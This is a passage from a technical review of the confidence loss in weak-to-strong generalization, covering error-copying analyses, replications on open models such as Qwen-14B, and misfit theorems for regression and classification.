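This is good evidence of where the gain arose, but weaker evidence of its cause than it may seem. On yes/no questions, any method that raises accuracy must raise a or lower b. A student that already repeats most of the supervisor's correct answers has little room to raise a, so nearly all of its improvement must appear as a lower b, whatever caused it. The same caution applies to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which cites the fall in agreement as support for a theory that links the student's gain to its disagreement with the supervisor.

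b also counts agreement that doesn't come from copying. A student that had never seen the weak labels would still get some hard questions wrong, and if the supervisor gets the same yes/no question wrong, their answers match. A fairer estimate of copying would subtract b for the ceiling model, which learned only from true labels.

The confidence loss strengthened a tendency that large students already had. Under plain imitation, without the loss, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. The trend also held when the researchers measured agreement with the supervisor by cross-entropy instead of by matching answers. They relate it to work on knowledge distillation, in which one model trains on another's predictions and often fits them surprisingly badly, even when it is large enough to fit them well.

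### Changing the supervisor's mistakes

If the loss works by stopping the student from copying errors, its effect should depend on how easy the errors are to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this by making artificial weak labels. They started from the true labels and flipped enough of them to match the error rate of a real weak model, but chose which ones to flip in different ways:

- items picked at random
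- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

The experiments compared simulated label errors with labels from the real weak supervisor on three datasets. Performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the kinds of error, although every set of labels was equally accurate. With labels from the real supervisor, the student often improved at first and then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes, and the confidence loss reduced this imitation. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, the student learned the mistakes much faster, presumably because length is an easy cue. When labels were flipped at random, the student often kept improving throughout training.

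A theory that describes the supervisor only by its error rate can't predict these results. It also needs to describe how well the student can model those errors.

In another case of the linear-probe experiment on science questions, the researchers mixed the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor built from 300 of the student's own features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it reached roughly the accuracy of the supervisor without the noise but did not exceed it.

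A weak supervisor can also limit a student when its labels are correct. In separate runs, the researchers trained models on true labels but only for easy examples, as might happen if a supervisor could label nothing else reliably. On the full test set, models trained on easy chess puzzles beat the same models without fine-tuning, but on puzzles rated above 2000 they did about as well or slightly worse. On the language tasks, accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder examples, even with the number of examples held constant, except for small models given examples beyond their ability. So a student can fall short of its ceiling even when every label is correct, and a loss that only prevents it from copying wrong labels would not close that part of the gap.

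In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence of the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question. The weak supervisor's answer determined whether it said "correct" or "incorrect", so the student could match the supervisor perfectly by reading that one word.

Average PGR under plain imitation fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002, with a reported spread of ±0.003. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108, so nearly all of the loss's advantage disappeared. The researchers note that the loss still gave non-trivial gains on several datasets, but the spread is more than twice the mean, so the average is compatible with no effect.

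The warm-up probably explains this. The loss protects correct answers only if the student learns the task before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. When the prompt contains the supervisor's label, repeating that label is the easiest rule to learn, and the student probably learns it before the protection begins. Its answers then match the supervisor's, and the confidence term can only preserve disagreements that already exist.

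This experiment is probably the most informative for a theory of the loss, because the gain collapses when the only change is how easily the student can copy the supervisor. The student's questions, its pretraining and the supervisor's error rate all stay the same.

### Explanations that the experiments leave open

These results fit Burns and colleagues' explanation that the loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor and so copy fewer errors. At least two other explanations also fit most of the results.

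Ordinary regularisation is one. A regulariser is anything that discourages a model from fitting its training labels too closely, and with flawed labels almost any such restraint might help. The researchers did try several standard kinds, and they report no significant improvement from any of them:

- stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
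- LoRA, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change each layer
- averaging the weights over the course of training
- a loss function designed for noisy labels

This is evidence against the idea that any restraint on the student would have worked. But the researchers did not tune these methods carefully, and they say weight regularisation may matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well.

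EleutherAI suggests that regularisation and reduced copying can be seen as the same thing. On this view, the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rough heuristics than for the true task, since the heuristics produced the labels. But a pretrained student starts with a strong prior in favour of the true task, so anything that gives this prior more weight relative to the labels should help. The confidence loss does that by adding the student's own answers to the target. This plausible account would also explain why the generic methods failed, since small weights or a low-rank update need not favour the answers that pretraining made likely. It leaves open whether the loss preserves what the student knew at the end of the warm-up or keeps improving those answers through self-training. An experiment could test this by freezing the student's answers at the end of the warm-up and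 using them as fixed targets.

The other rival explanation is the class prior. The batch threshold builds in the assumption that half of the answers are "yes", which is true of these datasets and which plain imitation doesn't directly provide. This could help a lot when a student ranks the examples well but answers "yes" too often. For example, a student that ranks 100 balanced items perfectly but answers "yes" to 70 of them gets 20 wrong, and moving its threshold would correct all 20. A supervisor that leans towards one answer could easily produce such a student, and the balancing would then correct its answers without changing how it ranks the examples.

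Two observations suggest that this is not the main source of the gain. Balancing made little difference for most models and datasets, and the researchers describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. On a balanced dataset, a well-calibrated supervisor's probabilities of "yes" average about one half, so a student that imitates them has no strong bias toward either answer to correct. But balancing did help in a few settings, and the paper does not give the median PGR at the widest gap without it, so we can't tell how much, if any, of the rise from 25% to 80% comes from the prior.

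### Two reasons the results may be optimistic

Burns and colleagues warn that two features of their setup may make weak-to-strong training in general look more effective than it is, and the confidence loss depends on both.

The first is what they call pretraining leakage, the possibility that the students had already seen the tasks in web text. A future system might acquire superhuman abilities without such examples, for instance through reinforcement learning. The researchers conjecture that leakage helps prompting even more than it helps fine-tuning, which would weaken the comparison between the two.

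The researchers checked once, with image models, whether a student can outperform its supervisor on a task whose labels it never saw in pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the students were two networks pretrained on images without labels. The researchers trained linear probes on the students' frozen features with AlexNet's labels. Both students outperformed AlexNet. The smaller one reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%, and the larger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. This training only imitated AlexNet's labels, and there is no matching check for the confidence loss.

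The later paper *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tracks two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, through hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints. Students outperform their supervisors only after enough pretraining, and the gains correlate with how far the model represents high-level concepts as linear directions in its activations. This supports the idea that the gains depend on what the student learned in pretraining. But the paper does not test whether they come from leaked answers or general understanding, and both grow as pretraining proceeds.

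The other caveat in the 2023 paper is that the supervisors' errors may have been harder to copy than human errors will be for a future system. In the experiment that made errors easiest to copy, by putting the supervisor's label in the prompt, the loss recovered almost none of the performance gap.

Other models show the same pattern, though less dramatically. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students gained more from weak-to-strong training when their mistakes before training overlapped less with the supervisor's (r = −0.85 between similarity and gain). Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap, since a much better student differs more from its supervisor and also has more room to improve. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation shrinks to −0.35, which is still statistically significant (p < 0.01).

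## Has the gain held up on other models and tasks?

OpenAI has not released the models behind the original result, so later researchers have tested the confidence loss on open models, with students of up to 14 billion parameters. In these tests the loss usually helped a little and sometimes hurt. In the closest replication of the original experiment, it raised PGR by about 15 percentage points at best, compared with roughly 55 points in the original at the widest gap between supervisor and student.

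### The closest repetition

The experiments in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* follow the original design most closely. The researchers ran OpenAI's released code with its default settings on yes/no versions of three public datasets: SciQ (science questions), BoolQ (questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (reading questions that need common sense). The student was always Qwen-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The supervisor was either GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, or Qwen-1.8B, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the student.

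| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Plain imitation | Confidence loss | Ceiling | PGR, plain imitation | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 93.4 | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 89.9 | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 89.7 | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 45% | 59% |
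| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 89.9 | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 21% | 21% |

With GPT-2's labels, plain imitation recovered 24% of the gap on average, close to the original 25%, and the confidence loss raised this to only 26%. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, the confidence loss raised the average from 28% to 38%. These averages cover only three datasets, while the original figures are medians over 22, but the choice of datasets alone can hardly explain the difference between 26% and the original result of nearly 80%.

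On BoolQ, Qwen-14B trained with the loss on GPT-2's labels scored 2.7 points below GPT-2. Because the questions are yes/no, the student was wrong in more than half of the cases where the two disagreed, so keeping its own answers there lowered its accuracy overall. But the same student reached 90% on BoolQ with true labels, and with Qwen-1.8B's better labels the loss added 15 points of PGR. GPT-2's labels apparently did too little to bring out Qwen-14B's ability before the confidence term took effect.

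Even the larger PGR gains can come from few additional correct answers. With Qwen-1.8B's labels on SciQ, a 1.4-point rise in accuracy, or about 14 questions in a test set of 1,000, raised PGR by 15 points.

The researchers also ran the product loss, which was clearly weaker than the confidence loss in the original experiments. With GPT-2's labels, the two losses had PGRs within 5 points of each other on every dataset. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, they were about equal on SciQ and BoolQ, and the product loss was 15 points ahead on CosmosQA. In theory, the confidence loss has the advantage that it can stop the copying of weak labels rather than just slow it, but this doesn't seem to have mattered much for Qwen-14B.

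The paper's own method extends the idea of relying on the student's answers. A classifier estimates whether the student can answer a question correctly. If so, the student trains on its own answer; if not, it trains on a weak label smoothed towards the labels of similar questions. This method beat the confidence loss in all six cases, by 4 to 26 points of PGR.

However, the comparison is uneven, because the classifier learns from true labels on a separate science dataset, ARC. The researchers also tried training the student on that task without changing any of the weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as supervisor, this alone gave PGRs of 64%, 33% and 30% on the three datasets, which matched or beat the confidence loss. Some of the method's advantage therefore probably comes from the extra labelled data.

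### A weight that varies by example

In 2024, Guo and colleagues proposed an adaptive version of the loss for vision models. *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025) uses both versions as baselines for an image model. It explains that the adaptive version replaces the fixed α, which is the same for every example, with a weight on the student's own prediction that depends on confidence. The student can therefore follow the weak label on some examples and its own prediction on others.

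The adaptive loss transferred poorly to Qwen-14B, though in principle it should help, since some of the student's answers are more reliable than others. With GPT-2's labels, it did worse than plain imitation on all three language datasets, by 12 to 19 points of PGR. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, it gained 16 points on SciQ and 9 on BoolQ but lost 12 on CosmosQA. A student's confidence helps decide when it should overrule its supervisor only if its more confident answers are more often correct.

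### Judging chat replies

The loss originally failed on chat preferences. Two later papers tested a weaker and a stronger version of it on this kind of data.

Yao and colleagues used models from the GPT-2 family, trained on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs of replies from CAI-Harmless, where the label marks the less harmful reply. They set α to 0.2 because their batches held only 16 examples and they wanted to limit the instability the confidence term might cause. The confidence loss improved the students slightly. They also tried keeping the confidence term but replacing the cross-entropy on the weak labels with reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of label and prediction. This version consistently beat the one with ordinary cross-entropy.

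Three of the same researchers took part in a larger comparison. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared the confidence loss with plain imitation in 17 settings. On CAI-Harmless, with GPT-2 models, the accuracies were:

| Supervisor and student | Plain imitation | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium | 93.05 | 92.81 |
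| GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large | 93.88 | 94.51 |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | 95.47 | 95.40 |

The other 14 settings look similar, with the clearest gains for larger students on the harder tasks.

| Task | Models | Plain imitation | Change with the confidence loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harmful reply (CAI-Harmless) | Qwen, 3 pairs | 96.0 to 96.5 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| More helpful reply (HH-RLHF) | GPT-2 family, 3 pairs | 66.2 to 67.9 | 0.0 to +0.2 |
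| More helpful reply (HH-RLHF) | Qwen, 3 pairs | 66.0 to 68.5 | +0.4 to +1.7 |
| Positive or negative product review (Amazon) | Qwen, 3 pairs | 95.5 to 96.4 | +0.3 to +0.6 |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | AlexNet with 2 students | 61.7 and 66.7 | 0.0 and +1.4 |

The confidence loss beat plain imitation in 11 of the 17 settings and did worse in 6, with an average change of +0.35 points. These results may overstate the gain, because Xu and colleagues tried six combinations of weight and warm-up for the confidence loss and reported the best one, while plain imitation has neither to tune. They also tested two losses that combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, again reporting the best hyperparameters. The better of those two beat the confidence loss in all 17 settings.

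The results on helpful replies are the most interesting because the original loss failed on this kind of task. The loss helped in all six pairs, but the three gains with GPT-2 models are at most 0.15 points, too small to mean much on a test set of 4,000 items. The largest gain, 1.7 points, came when Qwen-1.8B supervised Qwen-14B. With plain imitation, Qwen-14B reached only 66.0%, while the smaller Qwen-7B reached 68.5% with the same supervisor. The confidence loss raised Qwen-14B to 67.7%, still below the smaller model.

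Chat preferences have remained hard for other methods too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.23 by hand, which they used as the baseline for AI agents that search for better weak-to-strong methods. That result does not isolate the effect of the confidence loss.

### Image recognition and misleading backgrounds

Burns and colleagues tested only plain imitation in their AlexNet experiment on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues tested the confidence loss in their version of the experiment. It changed nothing for the smaller student, a ResNet-50, and added 1.4 points of accuracy for the larger one, a ViT-B/8. That is about 8 points of PGR if the supervisor and ceiling accuracies from the 2023 experiment roughly apply, though the training procedures differ. The result follows the original pattern, in which the larger student benefited more.

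The confidence loss's best later result may come from a different image task. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, used Waterbirds, a dataset in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In its standard training set, about 95% of the birds appear against the expected background, so a model can score well by looking at the water or land and ignoring the bird. The researchers froze the features of pairs of pretrained vision models and trained only the final classification layer. They searched over α values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the loss.

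They report the confidence loss's results as a difference from those of their own method, which retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives the loss's gain over plain imitation. The gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 55% accuracy counts as 10%.

| Supervisor's training data | Student's training data | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in accuracy on the worst group |
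|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds balanced | 5% unexpected backgrounds | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 5% unexpected backgrounds | Backgrounds balanced | 1.8% | 28.7% |

The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model is least accurate. In the second row, the supervisor learned from data where the background nearly always predicted the type of bird, so it presumably made most of its mistakes on birds with unexpected backgrounds. Students easily copy systematic errors like these. The confidence loss helped most in that case, mainly on the worst group, as we would expect if the student's features separate the bird from its background better than the supervisor's do.

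But the loss raised average accuracy by less than 2%, and the researchers' own method did better on both measures, with relative gains in average accuracy of 6.3% and 7.7%. The result also comes from linear probing, not full fine-tuning.

### A stand-in for the loss on closed models

The confidence loss needs access to the student's probabilities and training code, which providers of closed models usually don't offer. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, so they had to approximate the loss. They included each training question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own.

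The task was to answer questions in the style of a pirate. Four small open models, told to talk like pirates, wrote the weak answers, which had the right style but often the wrong facts. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored the student's answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. On a set of 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the average scores over the four supervisors were:

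| Training method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Each question with both answers (stand-in for the confidence loss) | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Strong model rewrites the answers after seeing weak examples | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The stand-in protected the student's knowledge, but the student learned much less of the intended style. The third row shows the researchers' own method, in which the strong model sees a few weak answers in its prompt, picks up the style from them and answers the remaining questions itself. The student then trains on these answers.

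The poor style score shouldn't be blamed on the confidence loss itself. Doubling the data corresponds roughly to α = 0.5, but with the student's answers fixed before any fine-tuning. Those answers aren't in pirate style, so half of the training data teaches the student not to talk like a pirate. In the original loss, the warm-up lets the student learn the task first, and its own answers are updated as it learns. The experiment is better evidence for why the warm-up matters. It also shows a drawback that yes/no accuracy doesn't measure. If the weak labels contain something the student should adopt, such as a style or a preference, any pull towards its old answers will work against that too.

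Somerstep and colleagues also argue that, to count as a success, a weakly supervised student should have to beat the same strong model without weak supervision, not merely its supervisor. Results in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) show how much this can matter. On five multiple-choice datasets, the supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6%. Qwen3-14B averaged 79.4% with no fine-tuning, 86.0% after plain training on weak labels and 87.0% after training on true labels. By the usual formula, the student would already have a PGR of 78% before any fine-tuning.

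Their supervisor had not been fine-tuned on the task, which widens the gap and so raises the PGR. A high PGR can mean little more than that training left the student's abilities intact. A loss that encourages the student to keep its own answers would therefore do well on PGR even if the student learned nothing from the labels.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues keep the training algorithm fixed and compare ways of choosing which weak labels to train on, so they don't use the confidence loss as a baseline. Their method trains a small network, on labelled data from another dataset, to predict whether the supervisor's answer is correct from the supervisor's internal activations. It then keeps only the answers with the highest scores. For Qwen3-14B this gave 87.1%, about the same as training on true labels. But plain training on weak labels was already within a point of the ceiling, so a better loss could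 add almost nothing.

### Why the gains might be smaller

The most obvious explanation is that many later experiments pair models that are closer in ability. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), for example, tests the loss with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one. Burns and colleagues saw little benefit when supervisor and student were similar in size.

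But the results for Qwen-14B don't fit this explanation. When GPT-2 was the supervisor, its accuracy was 23 to 29 points below the ceiling, depending on the dataset, and the loss raised average PGR by only 2 points. When Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor, its accuracy was 10 to 11 points below the ceiling, and the loss raised average PGR by 10 points. A wide gap in accuracy is therefore not enough to produce the original gain.

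On harmless replies and product reviews, plain imitation already reached 93% to 96%, which left the confidence loss little room to raise accuracy. That doesn't explain why the loss lowered accuracy in five of the six harmlessness settings. It also doesn't explain the results on BoolQ and CosmosQA, where GPT-2's student was 18 to 24 points short of its ceiling.

A low α is probably one reason Yao and colleagues found only a modest gain. By the single-example calculation with a threshold of 0.5, a student at α = 0.2 keeps a "yes" only if the weak label gives "yes" a probability above 0.375. The student can therefore keep its own answer when the supervisor is nearly undecided, but it ends up copying a more confident supervisor. In the released code behind the Qwen-14B results, α goes up to 0.5, still below the 0.75 that Burns and colleagues used for their largest students. On Waterbirds, the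 researchers searched up to 0.8 and still found only small gains in average accuracy, so a higher α does not reliably bring a large gain. None of these papers reports how the result changes with α for a fixed pair of models.

Small batches make the half-and-half threshold only slightly noisier. For a student that ranks every example correctly, the share of wrong hardened answers rises from about 7% with batches of 32 to about 10% with batches of 16. The Qwen-14B experiments used batches of 32, like the original language experiments. Batch size can't be the main explanation, because the loss also failed on chat preferences, where Burns and colleagues used batches of 220 and the error would be under 3%. The noise is also easy to reduce, as EleutherAI did by using a running median.

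The balancing step is harder to assess because some later papers seem to have implemented a different loss. The original loss turns every prediction into a 0 or a 1, using the threshold to decide which. Xu and colleagues describe using the threshold to decide whether to harden a prediction, so that only the more confident half of each batch is hardened. If their code follows this description, the less confident half keeps its soft predictions as fixed targets. The confidence term then has zero gradient on those examples, because each target equals the model's current prediction.

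Their description of the warm-up is also odd. In their formula, the weight that rises from 0 during training multiplies the weak labels. If the formula is correct as written, the student begins by training entirely on its own answers, while its new final layer is still random. This may be only a notation error, since they say they follow Burns and colleagues.

Yao and colleagues mention a threshold but don't give its value. In their notation, the preferred reply always comes first in a pair, so the correct output is always above 0.5. If the pairs entered training in that order, a threshold chosen to split the hardened answers evenly would have made at least half of them wrong. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have avoided this. A balancing rule that doesn't fit the data could do more harm than not balancing at all.

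These doubts don't apply to the Qwen-14B experiments, which used OpenAI's code, although that code has the jump in its warm-up. The main remaining difference is the student. The original gain came mainly with the largest students, and Qwen-14B may know too little to benefit from keeping its own answers over GPT-2's labels. The largest original students also had the higher α, so we can't tell from the later results whether Qwen-14B fell short because of its ability or its α. Training a much stronger open model on GPT-2's labels, with α at both 0.5 and 0.75, would separate the two.

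## Do the misfit theorems cover the confidence loss?

The gains on open models have been small and uneven, so it would help to know in advance which students the confidence loss should improve. In the best-known theory of weak-to-strong training, a student gains at least as much as its misfit, the error that remains between its predictions and the weak labels after training. The theorems apply only to a student that has come as close to the weak labels as it can. The confidence loss makes students disagree more with their supervisors, but if the training objective holds a student back from the labels, more misfit can accompany either a better or a worse student.

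### The theorem for regression

The original result, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, concerns regression, where the answer is a number, such as an essay's score. The strong student's pretrained layers stay fixed and turn each input into a list of features. The student learns only a function of those features, such as a final linear layer, and its loss is the squared difference between its output and the weak label.

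Write f for the true answers, q for the weak labels, s for the student's predictions, and D(a, b) for the average squared difference between two sets of predictions over all inputs. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The functions that the student could learn form a convex set. This means that if it could learn two functions, it could also learn any weighted average of them. Linear layers satisfy this, because the average of two linear functions is linear.
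- One of those functions gives the true answer on every input. This assumption is called realisability.
- The student learns the function in the set with the smallest D(s, q). It imitates the weak labels as well as its features allow, and its objective contains nothing else.

The supervisor can be wrong in any way at all. Theorem 1 of the paper then gives

D(s, f) ≤ D(q, f) − D(s, q)

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit. A student with a misfit of 0.3 therefore has an error at least 0.3 lower than its supervisor's. The researchers interpret the misfit as mistaken knowledge that the student did not absorb from the supervisor.

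### The proof

The student's predictions are the projection of the weak labels onto the convex set, meaning the point in the set nearest to those labels. The proof shows that this projection is closer to the truth than the weak labels are.

1. The difference f − q is the sum of f − s and s − q. Squaring and averaging gives D(q, f) = D(s, f) + D(s, q) + 2C, where C is the average of (f − s)(s − q). If C is not negative, the theorem follows.
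2. Take a small step from the student's predictions towards the truth, to s + λ(f − s), with λ between 0 and 1. This point is a weighted average of s and f. Both lie in the convex set, so the new point does too.
3. The student is already the nearest point to the weak labels, so the new point can't be nearer. Its distance from the labels is D(s, q) + 2λC + λ²D(s, f), so 2λC + λ²D(s, f) must be at least zero.
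4. Dividing by λ leaves 2C + λD(s, f) ≥ 0. This holds for every λ, however small, so C cannot be negative.

The second step uses convexity and realisability, and the third uses exact imitation. The third step fails for a student trained with the confidence loss, because that objective doesn't make the student the nearest point to the weak labels.

For a linear layer, the student can also move away from the truth while staying within its set. The same argument therefore shows that C cannot be positive either, so the gain equals the misfit exactly. This probably explains why the gain almost exactly matched the misfit in the researchers' simulation. They generated 100 tasks from a random five-layer network and used a two-layer network as supervisor and an eight-layer one as student.

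The theorem also fits the linear-probe experiment in which Burns and colleagues built supervisors from the student's own features and saw hardly any improvement. Such a supervisor's predictions already lie in the student's set, so the projection doesn't change them, and both misfit and gain are zero.

### Two students with the same misfit

Suppose a task has only two inputs, with true answers (0, 0) and weak labels (1, 1). The student can vary its first prediction, but its features force the second to be 0. We measure error as a sum of squares instead of an average.

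The nearest point to (1, 1) that this student can reach is (1, 0). The supervisor's error is 1² + 1² = 2. The misfit is 1, because the student differs from the labels only on the second input. The student's error is also 1, because it can reproduce the supervisor's mistake on the first input but not on the second. This equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit, 2 − 1.

Suppose that some other objective moves the student away from (1, 0).

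| Student's predictions | Misfit | Weak error minus misfit | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the projection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The students (0, 0) and (2, 0) both have a misfit of 2, but the first is perfect and the second has twice the supervisor's error. Imitation gives the lowest misfit in the set, so no other objective can give a lower one. The increase in misfit depends only on the student's distance from the projection, so moving the same distance towards the truth or away from it raises misfit equally.

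The geometry still gives a weak guarantee for students near the projection. If the student has a linear layer, its error at the projection is A, and another objective adds e to its misfit, then its new error lies between (√A − √e)² and (√A + √e)². In the example, A and e are both 1, so the bounds are 0 and 4, the errors of the two students with a misfit of 2. If e were below about 0.17 in that example, the student would be sure to beat its supervisor. A student that departs slightly from imitation therefore keeps some of the gain from imitation, but the bound gives no reason to expect the departure itself to help.

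### The confidence loss as imitation of other labels

Training with the confidence loss is the same as ordinary training on a mixed target, m = (1 − α)q + αh, where h is the student's hardened prediction. Once the hardened predictions stop changing, the student is imitating fixed labels again, with m in place of q. For squared loss, Theorem 1 then bounds the student's error by the error of m minus the misfit with m. The paper doesn't make this substitution, but its proof allows it.

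With the same two inputs, a fixed threshold of 0.5 and α = 0.75, a student that starts at (0.2, 0) has hardened predictions of (0, 0), so its target is (0.25, 0.25) and it settles at (0.25, 0). The target's error is 0.125 and the student's misfit with the target is 0.0625. The student's error is also 0.0625, compared with 1 under plain imitation.

Now suppose the true answers are (1, 0), with everything else unchanged. Training doesn't use the true answers, so the student settles at (0.25, 0) again, now with an error of 0.5625. Plain imitation would have taken it to (1, 0), with zero error. In both cases the confidence term raised the misfit with the supervisor from 1 to 1.5625. In the second case the supervisor's error is only 1, so Theorem 1 with the original labels would require the student's error to be below zero.

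The theorem therefore guarantees that the student beats its mixed target. Whether that target is better than the supervisor's labels depends on how often the student's own answers are right, the same condition that came from counting disagreements on yes/no questions. The projection argument can't establish this condition because it takes the student's training labels as given.

### When the student cannot express the truth

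Theorem 2 of the same paper relaxes two of the assumptions. The best function available to the student may miss the truth by an average squared error of ε, and the student trains on n weakly labelled examples instead of the whole population. If all outputs are bounded, the inequality still holds with high probability, but with three extra terms on the right-hand side. One scales with √ε, so an ε of 0.01 adds a multiple of 0.1. The other two shrink with the fourth root of n, so halving them takes 16 times as much data. The theorem does not specify the constants.

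The molecular experiments in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggest that the extra terms can be large. The student was MolBERT, a language model pretrained on chemical structures, and the supervisors were small two-layer transformers. They predicted physical properties such as solubility. The gain generally followed the misfit, both here and in experiments where language models scored essays and French reviews. But on the solubility dataset, weak error minus misfit was −0.89 for one supervisor, while its student's actual error was 1.39, so the extra terms must account for at least the difference of 2.28.

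One proposed rule for choosing among several weak supervisors is to pick the one with the lowest weak error minus misfit. The rule found the best student on two of the three molecular datasets. On the third, it chose a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. Every student imitated its own supervisor with the same loss, so the rule's success is not evidence that raising a student's misfit by other means would help. The rule also needs true labels to measure the supervisor's error.

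In another simulation they swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network supervised the two-layer one. The misfit then roughly equalled the amount by which the student did *worse* than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they cut pretraining from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. The misfit measures only how far apart the student and supervisor ended up, and the claim that the student is nearer to the truth depends on realisability.

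Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, derive exactly how the gain changes when realisability fails. For a student that projects the labels onto a linear space, the gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express, minus the part of the truth that it cannot express. They construct two cases with the same inputs, weak labels and student but different true answers, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. The misfit is 1 in both, but the student's error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one case (4.25 against 3.25) and 3 lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25).

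Their analysis covers only students whose predictions are linear in the labels, meaning that training on a mixture of two sets of labels gives the same mixture of the two students' predictions. Linear layers trained with a weight penalty or early stopping still have this property, but the formula for the gain then has an extra term, so the gain is no longer a simple difference of two parts. Students trained with the confidence loss don't have this property, because a small change in one label can push the student's prediction across the threshold, which makes the target for that example jump by α.

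### Yes/no questions

Most results for the confidence loss come from classification with cross-entropy, where the squared-loss theorem does not apply directly. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the projection argument to Bregman divergences, a wider family of losses.

To define a Bregman divergence, take a smooth bowl-shaped function ψ and draw its tangent at a point y. The divergence B(x, y) is the height of the curve above that tangent at another point x:

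B(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

With ψ(x) = x², the divergence between 3 and 1 is 9 − 1 − 2 × 2 = 4, the squared difference. With ψ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the divergence is the KL divergence. Every Bregman divergence is zero when x equals y and positive otherwise, but swapping x and y usually changes its value.

Projections onto convex sets behave in nearly the same way under a Bregman divergence as under squared distance. Write KL(a, b) for the average KL divergence over all inputs, with a in the label's place and b in the prediction's. If the student's set is convex and contains the truth, and the student minimises KL(s, q), then

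KL(f, s) ≤ KL(f, q) − KL(s, q)

The left side is the ordinary measure of error, the student's cross-entropy with the truth, apart from a constant. But the theorem reverses the training objective, using KL(s, q), with the student's prediction first, where ordinary training minimises KL(q, s), with the weak label first. Yao and colleagues independently proved the same inequality as their Theorem 2, for any number of possible answers. Their Theorem 3 allows for finite data and imperfect features, with extra terms that shrink with the square root of n instead of the fourth root.

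The reversed loss penalizes confident students slightly less. For a weak label of 0.8 and a student prediction of 0.95, the reversed loss is 0.094 and the ordinary loss is 0.140. But both losses are lowest when the student matches the label, so a student that could fit each label separately would still learn to copy its supervisor.

The convexity assumption is harder to satisfy in classification than in regression. Yao and colleagues relate their assumption to training the last linear layer, since linear functions form a convex set. But a classifier passes that layer's output through a sigmoid, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that the resulting probabilities do not form a convex set. For example, if a layer has one weight and no bias, and its input feature takes the values 1 and 2, a weight of 0 gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a weight of ln 9 gives 0.9 and 0.988. No weight gives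 the averages of these probabilities, 0.7 and 0.744, because a layer that gives 0.7 on the first input must give 0.845 on the second. Xu and colleagues later described the convexity assumption as typically violated in deep classification models.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the probabilities of k separate classification layers on the same features. This restores the inequality up to an error proportional to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many layers. The proof also requires the layers' probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, but the confidence term pushes them toward those values.

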